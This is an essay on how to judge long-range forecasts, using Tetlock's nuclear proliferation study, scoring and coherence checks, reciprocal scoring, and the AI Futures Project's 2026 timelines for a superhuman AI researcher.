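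Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in the study, including its small samples and its crude measure of expertise. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and had to round anything below 5% down to zero, so a 4% risk was recorded the same way as no risk. As a result, 65% of all the forecasts were zero.

Another weakness is that three countries determine the proliferation result. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of candidate and horizon as separate cases, but Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests alone count as a "yes" in five of them. The evidence for the specialists' advantage is therefore weaker than the significance tests suggest.

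### The sceptical and the moderate reading

Sceptics think that small, unforeseeable events change the course of history, so any apparent skill at forecasting decades ahead is luck. They can point out that the researchers chose slow-changing subjects, that the period was fairly calm, and that expertise didn't improve forecasts of border changes. The proliferation questions were perhaps easy too, since anyone who read a good newspaper could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil.

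Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists' advantage remains when only harder cases count. They test this on the three countries that went nuclear, on those three plus Iran, and on those three plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The three-country test is a poor one because it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities. The specialists' lower probabilities for countries that didn't go nuclear are better evidence.

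Moderates think that predictability depends on the subject. Building a bomb has physical requirements that specialists understand well, whereas the causes of secession are less clear. Moderates can also cite shorter-range evidence from Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy reports that ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly a year ahead, while "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record, were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

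The moderate reading seems to fit the evidence better, but only for a narrow claim. In 2015, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The proliferation result is some evidence that people can, but it is weak evidence about subjects that change faster.

Tetlock and colleagues also criticise both sides of the debate for not saying in advance what would change their minds. They suggest that each side state a predictive distribution for the size of the specialists' advantage. In their example, sceptics expect an effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and moderates expect 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect for proliferation was 0.40, which would give the moderates a log score 6.7 better than the sceptics'. For borders it was about −0.08, which would favour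 the sceptics by 1.8. The researchers made up these distributions after seeing the results, so they only illustrate the method.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Studies like Tetlock's are rare. Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more to find out how accurate they were, and concluded that it could learn very little from them.

Many of these forecasts were too vague. A 1964 forecast gave 1972 to 1988 as the period when reliable weather forecasts would be in use, but did not define "reliable". Another from that year gave 1971 to 1991 for a central data store with "wide access". That forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

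Other forecasts were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing. A 1967 forecast predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even a clear forecast with good data is hard to judge if it has no probability attached. In 1972, a forecaster expected carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 90% interval of 365 to 395 would have contained the outcome, but one of 375 to 385 would not. Similarly, someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident and badly overconfident if they were 90% confident.

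The forecasts usually lacked baselines too, so a long list of correct predictions may only mean that the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts.

A forecaster can make a vague question scoreable by naming a judge. The forecasting platform Metaculus once asked whether developers of a disputed nuclear technology would have "fairly convincing evidence" for it by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and a panel of three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. A drawback is that participants also have to forecast how the judges will think.

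### Checking probabilities before the deadline

Nobody can score a 50-year forecast for 50 years, but we can detect some errors much sooner. The simplest check is whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25.

Tetlock and colleagues compared people's 10- and 25-year forecasts with the figures implied by their five-year forecasts. On average, the longer forecasts differed by 8 percentage points from the figures given by compounding and by 10 points from those given by simple addition. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their probabilities too little for the longer horizons. The table compares the average answers to the nuclear-war question with the result of compounding each group's ten-year figure.

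| Years from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Compounded from 10 years | Others | Compounded from 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' average forecasts fit a constant yearly risk well, but the others' don't. Part of this difference arises because the others disagreed more among themselves. When people assume different yearly risks, their average long-range forecast is lower than the figure obtained by compounding their average yearly risk, even if each person's forecasts are consistent.

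Tetlock and colleagues argue that coherent forecasters were also more accurate, but their evidence is mixed. Among people whose five-year forecasts were above zero, the proliferation specialists were closest to the formula, but in a regression, specialists were not significantly closer to it than the others. Forecasters can also easily be coherent without knowing the subject, since forecasting 0% at every horizon fits the formula perfectly.

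Revisions offer another check on forecasts. They should average zero, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. If an event has a constant 1% yearly risk, its chance of happening within ten years is 9.6%. If five years pass without it, the chance for the remaining five is 4.9%. That decline is predictable as long as the event doesn't happen, but the 4.9% chance that it happens in the first five years, raising the probability to 100%, exactly balances the decline.

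Revisions can also be too large. A well-founded 10% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This includes the squares of all later revisions, so on average they can add up to at most 0.09. A single move from 10% to 40% reaches that limit. Someone whose forecasts often swing this far and back is overreacting to news. This test needs many dated revisions, though, and few long-range forecasters have published enough of them.

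### Early indicators and other people's forecasts

A forecaster's short-range record may show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but in the nuclear-war question that record is weak evidence. The proliferation specialists had the better scores for the first 25 years because they gave lower probabilities and no war happened. The chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 78% if the yearly risk is 1% and 98% if it is 0.1%, so the absence of war favours the lower figure by only 1.25 to 1.

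If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have averaged a Brier score of 0.85 on these forecasts, compared with 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the harsher log score for such catastrophes. The track record would have made little difference here anyway, because the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Short-range accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's.

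For AI alone, the indicators do show differences in accuracy between forecasters. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. All these predictions concern one technology over one short period, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

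When no useful indicator exists, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, which scores each group on how well it predicts another group's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best guess about their answer is the most accurate answer.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary proper scoring against outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two co-authors proposed wider uses of the method, such as having forecasters predict how others will rate an explanation or a way of reducing a risk.

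The experiment needed questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for events decades away. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't penalize mistakes that all the groups share, because groups that overlook the same danger can still predict each other's forecasts accurately.

### When will AI match the best researchers?

Forecasts about AI show these problems over a much shorter horizon. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

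In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely in 2027.

The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

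That was a large error for a three-month forecast, but some of it may be measurement error. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

Naming a single year, 2027, also hides how much the group's methods differ:

| Method | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Group's main model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
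| Trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the software speed-up from more capable models | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates of AI's help | mid-2028 |

These dates span more than a year, but that range isn't a prediction interval. Each method has its own uncertainty, and several use data from the same company, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

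A forecast's headline year can also be its most likely year instead of its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in the year they thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 49% later. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is 2029.

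The group's previous revisions moved its dates both later and earlier. A new version of its model in late 2025 put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than before. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

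Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many people's November revisions should have come months earlier, because AI companies had already described their faster progress. If that's right, the revisions were predictable. Three moves in the same direction in 2026 don't prove this, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

The group's early indicators also conflicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, which they raised to about 75% in July. But the November estimate of AI's own contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone who checked only one of these indicators could have concluded that the scenario was too fast or too slow, depending on which one they checked.

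The probability also depends on the milestone. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz thought even the superhuman researcher had slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He also lists other events that people may mean by "timelines", from AI taking over AI research to a point where human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

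The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same post calls for a slowdown. If the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and no chance with one, a 30% chance of a slowdown lowers the overall probability to 42%.
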